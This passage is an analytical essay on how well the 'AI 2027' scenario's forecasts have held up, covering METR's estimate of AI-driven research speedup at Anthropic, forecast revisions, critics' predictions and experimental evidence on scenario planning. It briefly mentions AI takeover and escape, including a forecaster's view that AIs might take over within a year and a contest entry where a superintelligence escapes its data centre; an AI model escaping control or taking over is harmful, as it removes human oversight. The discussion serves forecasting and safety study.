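Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted their 15 numerical predictions into categories, averaged the paces within each category, and then averaged the categories. For instance, valuation scored 44 percent and revenue slightly over 100 percent, which together came to about 80 percent. The overall result was between 58 and 66 percent, depending on the kind of average, and they settled on roughly 65 percent.

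Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors prefer to average by category because they are more interested in what AIs can do with computing power than in how much of it companies have. This choice is sensible and lowered their own score, but it also gives more weight to their least reliable number, the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. That estimate scored only 17 percent, mainly because they decided after publication that AI was helping less in April 2025 than they had thought. The trend since then was about as steep as they had predicted, but it started lower.

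The pace can be turned into dates. In the story, takeoff fills 2027, which begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65 percent of the speed, these intervals become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in future. The simple version assumes that everything in the story stretches by the same factor. That is doubtful, since a company could fall behind on benchmarks and still automate its research on time.

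A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the estimated pace to about 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 percent. By then revenue was even further above the story's predictions, and valuations had roughly caught up with them. But the August review also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which was the poor result on SWE-bench. Some of the improvement may come from this change in which predictions were counted. The review also found the story less accurate about mid-2026 than about the start of the year. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the public was less concerned about AI than the story predicted, at least in the survey the authors had chosen to measure it.

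### How the forecast dates moved

The team's median dates for the automated coder moved later during 2025, ending with the delay of three to five years in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 2026 they moved earlier again.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

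Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts in April partly because METR had revised its tests, which made the recent trend look faster, and new models continued that trend. They shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by one model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

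On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote in the title of a new post that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this as an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. *AI 2027* puts it in August 2027, so after 19 months the forecast had returned to roughly the scenario's date.

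Forecasters should react to news, so frequent revisions aren't a fault in themselves. But if forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to guess the direction of their next revision. In 2026 the team revised its dates three times, moving them earlier each time. If each move were equally likely to go either way, three in the same direction would happen one time in four. The pattern might be chance, or the team might have reacted too slowly to the first signs.

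### A result the model thought very unlikely

The main reason for the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

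Lifland and colleagues based their reported 1.7-fold speedup from AI on this estimate. It put the measure, which had scored 17 percent in February, five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, their own model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November 2026 at under 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. If METR is right, the changes of December 2025 made the forecast worse, because they lowered the expected help from AI just before that help began to grow quickly.

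The estimate is uncertain, however. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less specialised in benchmarks than those of its rivals.

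The choice makes a large difference. If, as METR guessed, AI accounts for 80 percent of a twofold speedup in proportional terms, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same share of a 1.4-fold speedup is a factor of 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3, and the five-month lead would shrink or disappear. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. News reports gave a simpler account, with AP (2026) writing that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

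The low probability could also have been a reason to doubt METR. Suppose METR would report a result like this half the time if the speedup were real, and one time in ten if it weren't. Starting from 4 percent, the probability that the speedup is real rises to

(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 17 percent.

Lifland's team instead accepted METR's figure and looked for the flaw in their own model. This makes sense if they had little faith in the model to begin with, but in that case its earlier forecasts deserved less confidence too. They also had other evidence, because extending the trend in Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does again gave a superhuman researcher in late 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that METR's conclusion agreed with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves, and that METR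 had found no obstacle likely to stop the acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected other forecasters' reactions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Many others remained sceptical.

### How the critics did

Critics rarely publish timelines, so there is less to score, but Marcus made several predictions in his 2025 review. He doubted that reliable agents would really advance AI research by the end of that year, and he was largely right. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves concluded that AIs had helped a lot with coding in 2025 but less with other parts of research.

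Marcus was wrong to expect that agents like Agent-1 would remain in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years. By September 2025, five months after the story came out, Claude Code was earning revenue at an annual rate of over $500 million. If METR's report is correct, AI was the main cause of faster progress at a leading company by late 2026. Marcus's larger claim, that the story is too early by years if not decades, can't be judged yet. The story was somewhat too early about most of 2025, as he predicted, but only by a few months.

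The blogger Taylor Lunt published a list of predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025). The deadline is the end of 2027, so every verdict is provisional.

| Lunt's prediction for the end of 2027 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI isn't meaningfully improving itself | METR's estimate counts against it |
| People broadly accept that language models have reached a plateau | Unlikely, since METR found progress speeding up |
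| AI stays on task for much longer, especially on simple, well-specified work | Correct so far |
| AI can beat many video games it hasn't played before | Plausible after Pokémon Red |
| AI doesn't fully automate AI research | Not yet decided |

The predictions that look worst follow from Lunt's central argument that language models recall and combine information well but can't make really new connections. Lunt called everything on the list a guess based on intuition, and argued that *AI 2027* also consisted of such guesses, with more mathematics.

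Lifland replied to Lunt's list that he agreed with most of it as a median prediction, because the story had been a fast scenario for him. If 2027 is uneventful, Lunt will have been more accurate than the story, but not much more accurate than Lifland's actual beliefs. A fair comparison of the two forecasters would need probabilities from both. FutureSearch did give probabilities, with a median of 2033 for the superhuman coder. In October 2025 it added a note to its article *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) saying it was keeping the text as first published, which will make the comparison easier to check.

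### Why the scores are weak evidence

The people who wrote *AI 2027* also graded it. They published their spreadsheet and chose a method that lowered their score, which is reassuring, but they also decided what counted as a near miss. The outside review of the 2021 scenario wasn't entirely independent either. The reviewer changed several grades after showing them to Lifland, who was then working on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The reviewer also spent about an hour on the grades and mostly followed intuition.

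Some predictions are too vague to grade well. One of the 35 predictions from 2021 was "The hype is building". Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to make *AI 2027* "as concrete and quantitative as possible", but a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog still had to ask when Agent-0 and Agent-1 were due. The story's headings seemed to put the releases in December, while a graph shared online seemed to put them around the middle of the year. Six months is a large difference in a story that covers less than three years.

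Graders also have to decide which sentences are predictions. The evaluator of the 2021 scenario tried using o3-mini for this. It found two predictions the evaluator had overlooked, but it missed others and combined several into one. For the two years it graded, its correctness scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model could not search the web, so this gap exaggerates how much two careful people would disagree.

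Another problem is that people remember the forecasts that came true. *2025 in AI predictions* collects many that didn't, such as a claim that an AI would score 75 percent on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, when the best result was 37.2. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, counts three predictions for 2025 by heads of AI companies as wrong. Elon Musk expected chatbots to be smarter than humans, Sam Altman expected autonomous AIs to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code by the end of the year. Kokotajlo told Collier that moderate forecasters "keep getting wrecked", but these examples show that bold forecasts about AI can easily fail too.

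If 50 people had each written a scenario in 2021, each with a 5 percent chance of matching Kokotajlo's accuracy by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. People would now be discussing that scenario and not the others. With only five writers, the chance would be 23 percent. The true number was probably small, since Kokotajlo complained that hardly anyone wrote such scenarios. He also challenged critics of his mistakes to produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that had done better. This selection problem is less serious for *AI 2027*, because it became famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

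### Lists, surveys and science fiction writers

Scenarios can also be compared with forecasts that don't tell a story. AI Digest surveyed people about how AI would progress in 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. The respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, which was seven points too high, and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench and underestimated revenue, though its revenue figure was much closer. The questions and deadlines differ, so this doesn't show that the scenario was better overall. But the survey respondents were also too optimistic about benchmarks, which suggests that the story form didn't cause the scenario's similar error.

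The speedup in AI progress matters most for takeoff, but it is harder to compare. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on a range of tasks by 2027. Nobody can grade the answers unless AI meets that condition. But METR set the threefold threshold in advance, which few scenarios do, and its own estimate of the speedup for Anthropic in 2026 was still below it.

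The annual State of AI Report (2026) makes ten short predictions each year and grades them the next. For 2025 it recorded 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. With two points for a hit and one for a partial hit, the average is 0.9, compared with 1.34 for the 35 predictions from *What 2026 Looks Like*. The State of AI predictions may have been harder, though. A list of surprising predictions should have more misses than a story that also has to include obvious developments.

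A scale from the consultancy Arb Research tries to allow for this. Arb used it to assess predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Each prediction gets 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 means that it was already common knowledge and 5 that there was no trend to go on. Multiplying the two gives a score for "smartness". The evaluator of the 2021 scenario borrowed this scale and reported these averages. (The correctness figure is a little higher than the 1.34 that follows from the evaluator's own table.)

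| | Correctness | Smartness | Smartness ÷ correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2022 to 2024 | 1.43 | 3.37 | 2.4 |
| Asimov | 0.82 | 2.50 | 3.0 |

The last column, which isn't in the evaluation, gives the average difficulty of the predictions that earned points. Kokotajlo was right more often, but mostly about developments that experts already expected or that continued an existing trend. Asimov's successes were harder on average. He was also predicting an average of 36 years ahead, while Kokotajlo's graded predictions reached about three years at most. Different people scored difficulty for the two writers, so a gap of this size could partly reflect differences in how strictly they graded.

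### The predictions that aren't due

A correct prediction supports a forecast only to the extent that competing views made the outcome seem less likely. *AI 2027* agrees with more cautious views, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's, about much of 2025. Suppose the events of 2025 had a probability of 60 percent if a fast takeoff is coming and 50 percent if it isn't. A reader who initially gave a fast takeoff a 20 percent chance should then raise that only to about 23 percent.

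When Collier asked how much his record should make her trust the rest of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo similarly answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The new story extends fewer years ahead than the old one but includes more technological changes, including AIs that learn continually and entirely new designs. In February 2026, he and Lifland had guessed that even at the end of the year it would be hard to be very confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

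The story's dates for early 2027, above all the arrival of the superhuman coder in March, will tell the two views apart more clearly.

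## Does working with scenarios improve judgement?

Working with scenarios can reveal possibilities people had overlooked and lead them to prefer more flexible plans. Evidence on whether it makes forecasts more accurate is mixed. One well-known exercise made experts' forecasts worse, while a short course in scenario thinking made forecasters slightly more accurate.

An exercise can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. Officials who spend a day imagining a war might come away with a good evacuation plan but greatly overestimate how likely the war is. Researchers can measure accuracy by comparing forecasts with events. Discovery is harder to measure, because nobody knows what people would have thought of without the exercise. Plans are also hard to judge, since a good plan can fail through bad luck.

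### When imagining more makes forecasts worse

Consultants sell scenario exercises to companies as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested such exercises on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Econlib (2006), he had the experts imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and many futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent.

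Tetlock blamed the vivid details. An expert starts with the vague idea of Canada breaking up, then pictures Quebec leaving, the Atlantic provinces holding on to Ontario and Alberta considering joining the United States. Each story seems possible, and the other possibilities become harder to keep in mind. The Tel Aviv doctors in Redelmeier's study had made a similar mistake when they gave four mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to 164 percent.

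The forecasts also became less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. An invented example shows the cost. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 70 percent chance of staying as it is, 20 percent of becoming a looser federation and 10 percent of breaking up, and the exercise changes these figures to 75, 48 and 35. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the result, counting 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. If Canada stays as it is, the expert's score goes from

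(0.70 − 1)² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.14

to

(0.75 − 1)² + 0.48² + 0.35² ≈ 0.42.

Scaling the new figures down to total 100 percent leaves the score unchanged at 0.42. The expert has given too much weight to the dramatic outcomes.

The same change would have improved the score if Canada had broken up, so two cases can't show that scenario exercises usually reduce accuracy. But probabilities that add up to 158 percent are a mistake regardless of the outcome.

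Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain events with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and are more willing to change their minds. Foxes usually forecast better. But in this exercise, the foxes who specialised in the topic made the worst mistakes, while hedgehogs avoided overrating the strange scenarios by dismissing them. Perhaps the specialists knew enough to make each story convincing to themselves. If so, people who follow AI closely and pride themselves on being open-minded should be especially careful with AI scenarios.

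### A forty-five-minute course

Tetlock later helped to run a much larger experiment with a better result. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In its first year, 1,593 people answered survey questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. The researchers randomly assigned them to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

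Scenario training taught people to think up new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Trainees also learned not to predict too much change, and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Probability training taught people to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and avoid common errors such as overconfidence.

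Some people worked alone, some could see how others had forecast, and some worked in teams. These figures are simple averages of the three groups' Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Time of forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

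Overall, scenario training was better than no training, but probability training was better still. Nearly all the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, perhaps because thinking of possibilities helps most before there is much news to go on. Mellers and colleagues kept only probability training for the second year.

Even a small gain is unusual. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that there is limited evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases, and calls the training in this project a rare exception. But the scenario course both taught people to use their imagination and warned them about its dangers, so we can't tell from the experiment which helped. The forecasting questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average, and a method that helped with them may not help with forecasting AI over five years.

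In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019), 40 students in Turkey wrote scenarios about what would follow if the country banned Syrian refugees from entering. The government made that decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could check the students' forecasts. Without being asked for forecasts, students included up to 17 in their first scenarios, and on average 45 percent of these came true within six months. Students who made more forecasts were neither more nor less accurate. The 45 percent figure is hard to interpret because there was no comparison group, and a student could have scored higher by predicting only obvious outcomes.

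### Confidence and decisions

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature and found only three experiments on scenarios and managers' judgement, all with students. Two of them measured how scenarios affect confidence, and they got opposite results.

Paul Schoemaker (1993) asked business students to forecast figures such as a profit margin or market share, and to give a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the true value. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology students for forecasts fifty years ahead, on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had used scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because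 Schoemaker had no control group, or because his students knew more about their subjects.

The wider ranges that Schoemaker found are an improvement only if the original ranges were too narrow, as people's ranges often are. A forecaster whose 90 percent ranges already contain the truth nine times out of ten would become less well calibrated by widening them.

Phadnis and colleagues then tested people who make such decisions for a living. Company owners, transport executives and government planners advised American agencies on which roads, railways and ports to build over the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of several scenarios. The experts read their scenario, watched a video about it and discussed it in a group. Later they heard from the groups that had worked on the other scenarios. They said whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure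 they were, before the workshop, after working on their own scenario and after hearing about the others.

Experts at an ocean port were 81 percent confident on average both before and after the workshop, but they changed 70 percent of their individual judgements, either in their advice or in how sure they were of it. Experts at a state transport department changed 55 percent of theirs, and their share of "yes" answers fell from 80 to 73 percent. Experts who had worked with a single scenario became more favourable to investments that would be useful in it and less favourable to those that wouldn't. After working with several scenarios, experts preferred investments that left more options open.

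The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion might have changed some minds without any scenarios. But discussion alone doesn't easily explain why the changes depended on which scenario the experts used, since they hadn't chosen it. A reader of *AI 2027* may likewise come to favour policies that work well in that story, such as protecting model weights from theft. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners are more likely to stick to a first estimate when they work from one scenario.

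Reading a second scenario can cause a different error. Wicke and colleagues report work by their co-author Dilek Önkal, with Goodwin and Gönül (2017), on what they call the scenario-dilution effect. People who had based a forecast on one scenario could move it too far the other way after reading another. Similarly, a reader who brought a forecast for advanced AI forward to 2028 after reading a fast scenario might push it back to 2045 after a slow one, although neither story contained much new evidence.

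None of this shows whether the agencies ended up with better roads and ports. Phadnis and colleagues say too many other things affect the outcome. They also mention a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but successful companies may simply have more time and money for planning. A preference for flexible investments is sensible when the future is very uncertain, but flexibility usually costs something, and the experiments didn't test whether it was worth it.

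### Plausible without a probability

Scenario planners usually avoid probabilities and ask instead whether a story is plausible. They worry that probabilities rely too much on the past, and that people will ignore a serious danger once someone has given it a low probability. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, combined the definitions in the literature and found that a scenario should be a possible and plausible story about the future.

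*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) turns the usual criteria for scenarios into conditions a computer program can check. A scenario is plausible if it can happen, consistent if its parts don't contradict each other, relevant if it bears on the decision at hand, and challenging if it departs from what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set must also differ in structure instead of being variations on one story. None of these conditions concerns how likely a scenario is, and the program treats all scenarios in a set as equally plausible.

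To use the program, an analyst lists the possible events, what each one requires and changes, and what the people or countries involved want. In an example based on the 1973 oil crisis, oil exporters can keep up an embargo only while they act together, so the program rejects any story in which they split and the embargo continues. It then looks for every outcome that a limited number of events can produce and writes one scenario for each.

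Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Allowing up to five events, it produced scenarios in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of those pairs were at war by the start of 2026, and no other pair was. Someone who picked five pairs at random would have included all three only about 2 percent of the time:

(5 × 4 × 3) / (15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 0.022.

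However, an analyst who named the most hostile pairs of countries in 2021 might have done as well, and the researchers already knew which wars had happened when they published their choice of countries. In a second test, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included its blockage in March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. These are good results for discovering possible events, but a government also needs some idea of the odds to decide which war to spend most of its money preparing for.

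Readers may not distinguish plausibility from probability. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) cites Ricarda Schmidt-Scheele's 2020 research, among other work, as finding that people judge a story's plausibility by comparing it with what they already believe. A scenario that challenges those beliefs then seems implausible, even though planners want scenarios to be both plausible and challenging.

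Derbyshire and colleagues asked 264 people for a high and a low value for British house prices a year after a baseline of £264,244. The average gap between the two was about £76,000 for people asked for "probable" values, £91,000 for those asked for "plausible" ones and £193,000 for those asked for "surprising" ones. For COVID-19 deaths, the "probable" and "plausible" ranges did not reliably differ, but the "surprising" range was again much wider. The participants were online volunteers rather than experienced planners, and the researchers measured how extreme their answers were, not how accurate. Still, a team that wants to find overlooked dangers would probably do better to ask for surprises than for plausible stories.

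Plausibility also depends on who judges it. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether there is a binding international agreement. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. For example, it ruled out a government AI race between the United States and China without AI that could at least triple the speed of AI research, which removes 128 of the 512. But governments might start a race because they expect such AI, or wrongly believe that a rival has it. The think tank acknowledges that such judgements vary, and it asked outside experts to look for scenarios it had missed.

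### Ideas that came from writing and games

Kokotajlo's main argument for scenario writing is that it made him think of things he would otherwise have missed. For his 2021 story, he had to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings when millions of people asked, which led him to predict that users would tire of dull official answers. His idea that trailing companies might call for regulation also came from writing a scenario.

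His favourite example is the lie detectors that players invented during a tabletop exercise. If the leaders of both countries had to take a daily lie detector test on whether anyone under them was breaking a treaty, a government could cheat only if its own leaders didn't know. A treaty that had seemed impossible to enforce therefore became realistic.

These examples are good evidence that scenarios help people discover ideas, because an idea can be worth investigating even if it is unlikely to come true. They are also the ones Kokotajlo remembers and chose to tell. A list of questions or an ordinary conversation might have produced the same ideas in less time. The idea about lie detectors came from a group game, so other people's imagination may have helped more than the writing did.

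### Testing a policy with a story

Scenario scrutiny, the method behind *AI 2040*, has the clearer purpose of testing policies. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks everyone with an AI policy to write a believable story in which that policy works.

The team's best example of a scenario improving its judgement comes from planning what became *AI 2040*. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While working out the story, the team realised that a reliable agreement would need ways to check whether each side was keeping to it, and that many of these didn't exist yet. It added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop them, and gave such work a higher priority in its actual recommendations.

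The other examples show weaknesses that a story can expose. A call for "democratic" development of AI may contain no plan. Retraining programmes may make little sense if AI can also do the jobs that people retrain for. A government that wants to beat China to advanced AI has to decide what it would do with a year's lead. The AI Futures Project also recommends checking whether each actor in the story has a reason to behave as described, since a country that signs a treaty may still look for ways around it. One commenter objected that leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, and that a public insult could change American policy even if it changed nobody's interests. The team had allowed for such behaviour in a note, but asks writers to state the reason for it.

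The method can also lead people to reject good policies. The AI Futures Project argues that making companies legally liable for harm would do little in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain would still have to choose between losing its lead and running a dangerous AI. It accepts that liability might work well against other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, or as one part of a larger plan. For a modest policy like this, it suggests writing a story in which the policy matters, then asking how far the writer had to depart from the future they expected. But the answer depends on which future the writer considers normal, so two experts could test the same law and reach opposite conclusions.

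Passing the test doesn't prove much either. The team compares it to requiring a builder to submit drawings and cost estimates, which helps reject bad bids but doesn't show that a bid is the best. It also admits that writers may become too confident, overlook parts they don't understand and think a future more likely because they have described it in detail. It claims that scenarios still reduce confusion more than abstract arguments do, but it supports this with examples, not a comparison.

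In RAND's review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the methods for forecasting AGI are immature, because too few forecasts have been settled to show who is well calibrated and influential models have had too little independent checking. They advise governments to use forecasts to organise scenarios instead of planning around one date. They think governments should prepare for fast AI progress the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

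The review also recommends deciding in advance what would make a government change its plans. Two of its examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Such triggers let planners act without predicting a date. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, while people directed, checked and revised it. The review collects expert opinion and existing research, so it doesn't add experimental evidence that planning with scenarios works.

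### The contest and the workshops

Other people have found it hard to write good scenarios. When Kokotajlo's team offered prizes, the roughly fifteen entries disappointed the judges, who looked mainly for plausibility. In one entry, life stayed normal until a superintelligence suddenly escaped from its data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global government. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that either could happen but that he marked them down as implausible. Other entries skipped long periods or left important questions unanswered.

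Fifteen entries are too few to show that the method doesn't suit most people. The contest also had judges with strong views about the future of AI. If people find a story plausible when it matches their existing beliefs, such judges will tend to prefer stories that resemble their own. Kokotajlo did praise a scenario from outside his team, Rudolf Laine's *History of the Future*, for going through the years in order and covering politics, daily life and technology together.

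In Kokotajlo's workshops, participants write scenarios for three hours and spend another hour reading each other's work. At one workshop, the organisers taped the stories to a wall in order of how fast AI progressed, so that people could walk from the fastest to the slowest. Two writers could then find where their scenarios diverged, for example when one expected an intelligence explosion and the other a gradual change in the economy. Kokotajlo called it a wonderful way to start a conversation. He didn't report participants' forecasts from before and after the workshops, so the workshops show that scenarios can help people locate a disagreement, but not that anyone's judgement improved.

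### How to make scenarios more reliable

The most common proposal is to add branches to a scenario. Experiments by Phadnis and colleagues suggest that several scenarios help people choose flexible plans, but Tetlock's suggest that they can also make every outcome look too likely. The branches also have to differ on the point in question, but the two endings of *AI 2027* have the same date for the superhuman coder.

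Assigning probabilities at each fork would prevent the error that Tetlock found. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman coder a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and, if it does, gives governments a 60 percent chance of taking control of it within a year. The probability is 18 percent that the coder arrives and governments take control within a year, 12 percent that it arrives and they don't, and 70 percent that it doesn't arrive by the end of 2027. As long as the probabilities at every fork add up to 100 percent, so do those of all the branches, however vivid the stories are. The individual numbers can still be wrong. The method also works only if the branches exclude each other. GO-Science says its five scenarios don't, since it expects the real future to contain parts of each.

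The AI Futures Project points out that writing "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a story would be awkward. Writers could instead put the probabilities in the margin and mark which events continue a trend, which are guesses and which serve only to keep the story moving. It would also help to separate events that depend on chance from those the writer knows little about, because research can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. *AI 2027* already marks some guesses in its notes, but many readers missed its footnote about the most likely year, so marks would probably help careful reviewers more than the general public.

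Rival authors could correct errors that a writer can't see. Kokotajlo especially wants optimists at AI companies to explain, in at least a tenth of the detail of *AI 2027*, how they expect to make AI safe and who will control it. They could start from his team's story and change it where they disagree. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which opposing schools of thought stake their reputations on agreed bets. This would make it harder for either side to explain away a failure. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

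Dated questions have the best evidence behind them, because they can be scored in the way Mellers and colleagues used to compare methods. The Centre for Future Generations also wants governments to combine scenarios with specific numerical projections. For example, a story's claim that AI speeds up AI research could become the question "Will METR publish, by the end of 2027, an estimate of at least a threefold speedup at any company?" If one forecaster says 60 percent and another says 10 percent, their Brier scores will be 0.32 and 1.62 if it happens, and 0.72 and 0.02 if it doesn't. A single result wouldn't show who understands AI better, since events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen, but the results of twenty such questions would begin to show it.

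Sarma and colleagues would also like forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change if governments invested more or signed a treaty. These are more useful to a government than a plain date, because they concern things it can decide. They are also harder to score, because nobody can check what would have happened under a treaty that countries never signed. Some structural claims, such as that training will give AIs goals nobody intended, may not lead to a clear public result before the deadline. Forecasters who extract only the questions that are easy to settle could end up with an excellent record on benchmarks and revenue that provides little evidence about whether humans will stay in control.

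## Can a published scenario change the future it describes?

A published scenario can change events if its readers act on it. *AI 2027* reached the vice president of the United States, and its lead author has testified before the Senate. It is much harder to show that the scenario changed anyone's decisions.

### Forecasts that affect their own outcomes

A self-fulfilling forecast makes its own outcome more likely. If a newspaper predicts that a healthy bank will fail, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. A self-defeating forecast makes its outcome less likely. An engineer who warns that a dam will burst may persuade its owners to repair it, and the warning then looks like a failed prediction.

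Both effects make it harder to score a forecast, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. Suppose a reader thinks a danger is equally likely to be serious or slight. Without precautions, a serious danger has a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster, and a slight one has a 5 percent chance. No disaster happens. If everyone ignored the warning, the probability that the danger was serious falls from 50 percent to

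0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30 percent.

If people heeded the warning and their precautions would have cut the risk from a serious danger to 20 percent, the probability falls only to

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46 percent.

If people act on a warning, the lack of a disaster is weak evidence against the person who gave it. But anyone whose forecast fails can say that people listened, so they need to point to a decision that came after the warning and was big enough to matter. That excuse doesn't work for *AI 2027* and the slow progress of 2025. As late as 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that the heads of AI companies had agreed on the need to slow down but "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet".

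He also told senators that they could recognise a real slowdown if progress towards automating AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI fell below its trend. But progress could also fall below trend because the research had become harder. A drop in the share of computing power the two companies spend on AI research and development would be a better sign of a deliberate choice. He cited estimates that this share is about half and suggested reducing it to, for example, 10 percent.

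A forecaster can try to allow for the effect of publication. Suppose a catastrophe has a 60 percent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the true chance by half a point. Publishing 60 percent would reduce the chance to 30. The forecast *p* that remains correct after people react to it satisfies

p = 60 − p/2, so p = 40 percent.

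When forecasts are self-fulfilling, more than one can be correct. If everyone believes a bank will fail, it fails, and if everyone believes it is safe, it survives. If everyone believes the forecaster, either forecast would be accurate, so aiming for accuracy doesn't settle which one to publish.

### Does aiming for accuracy hide people's choices?

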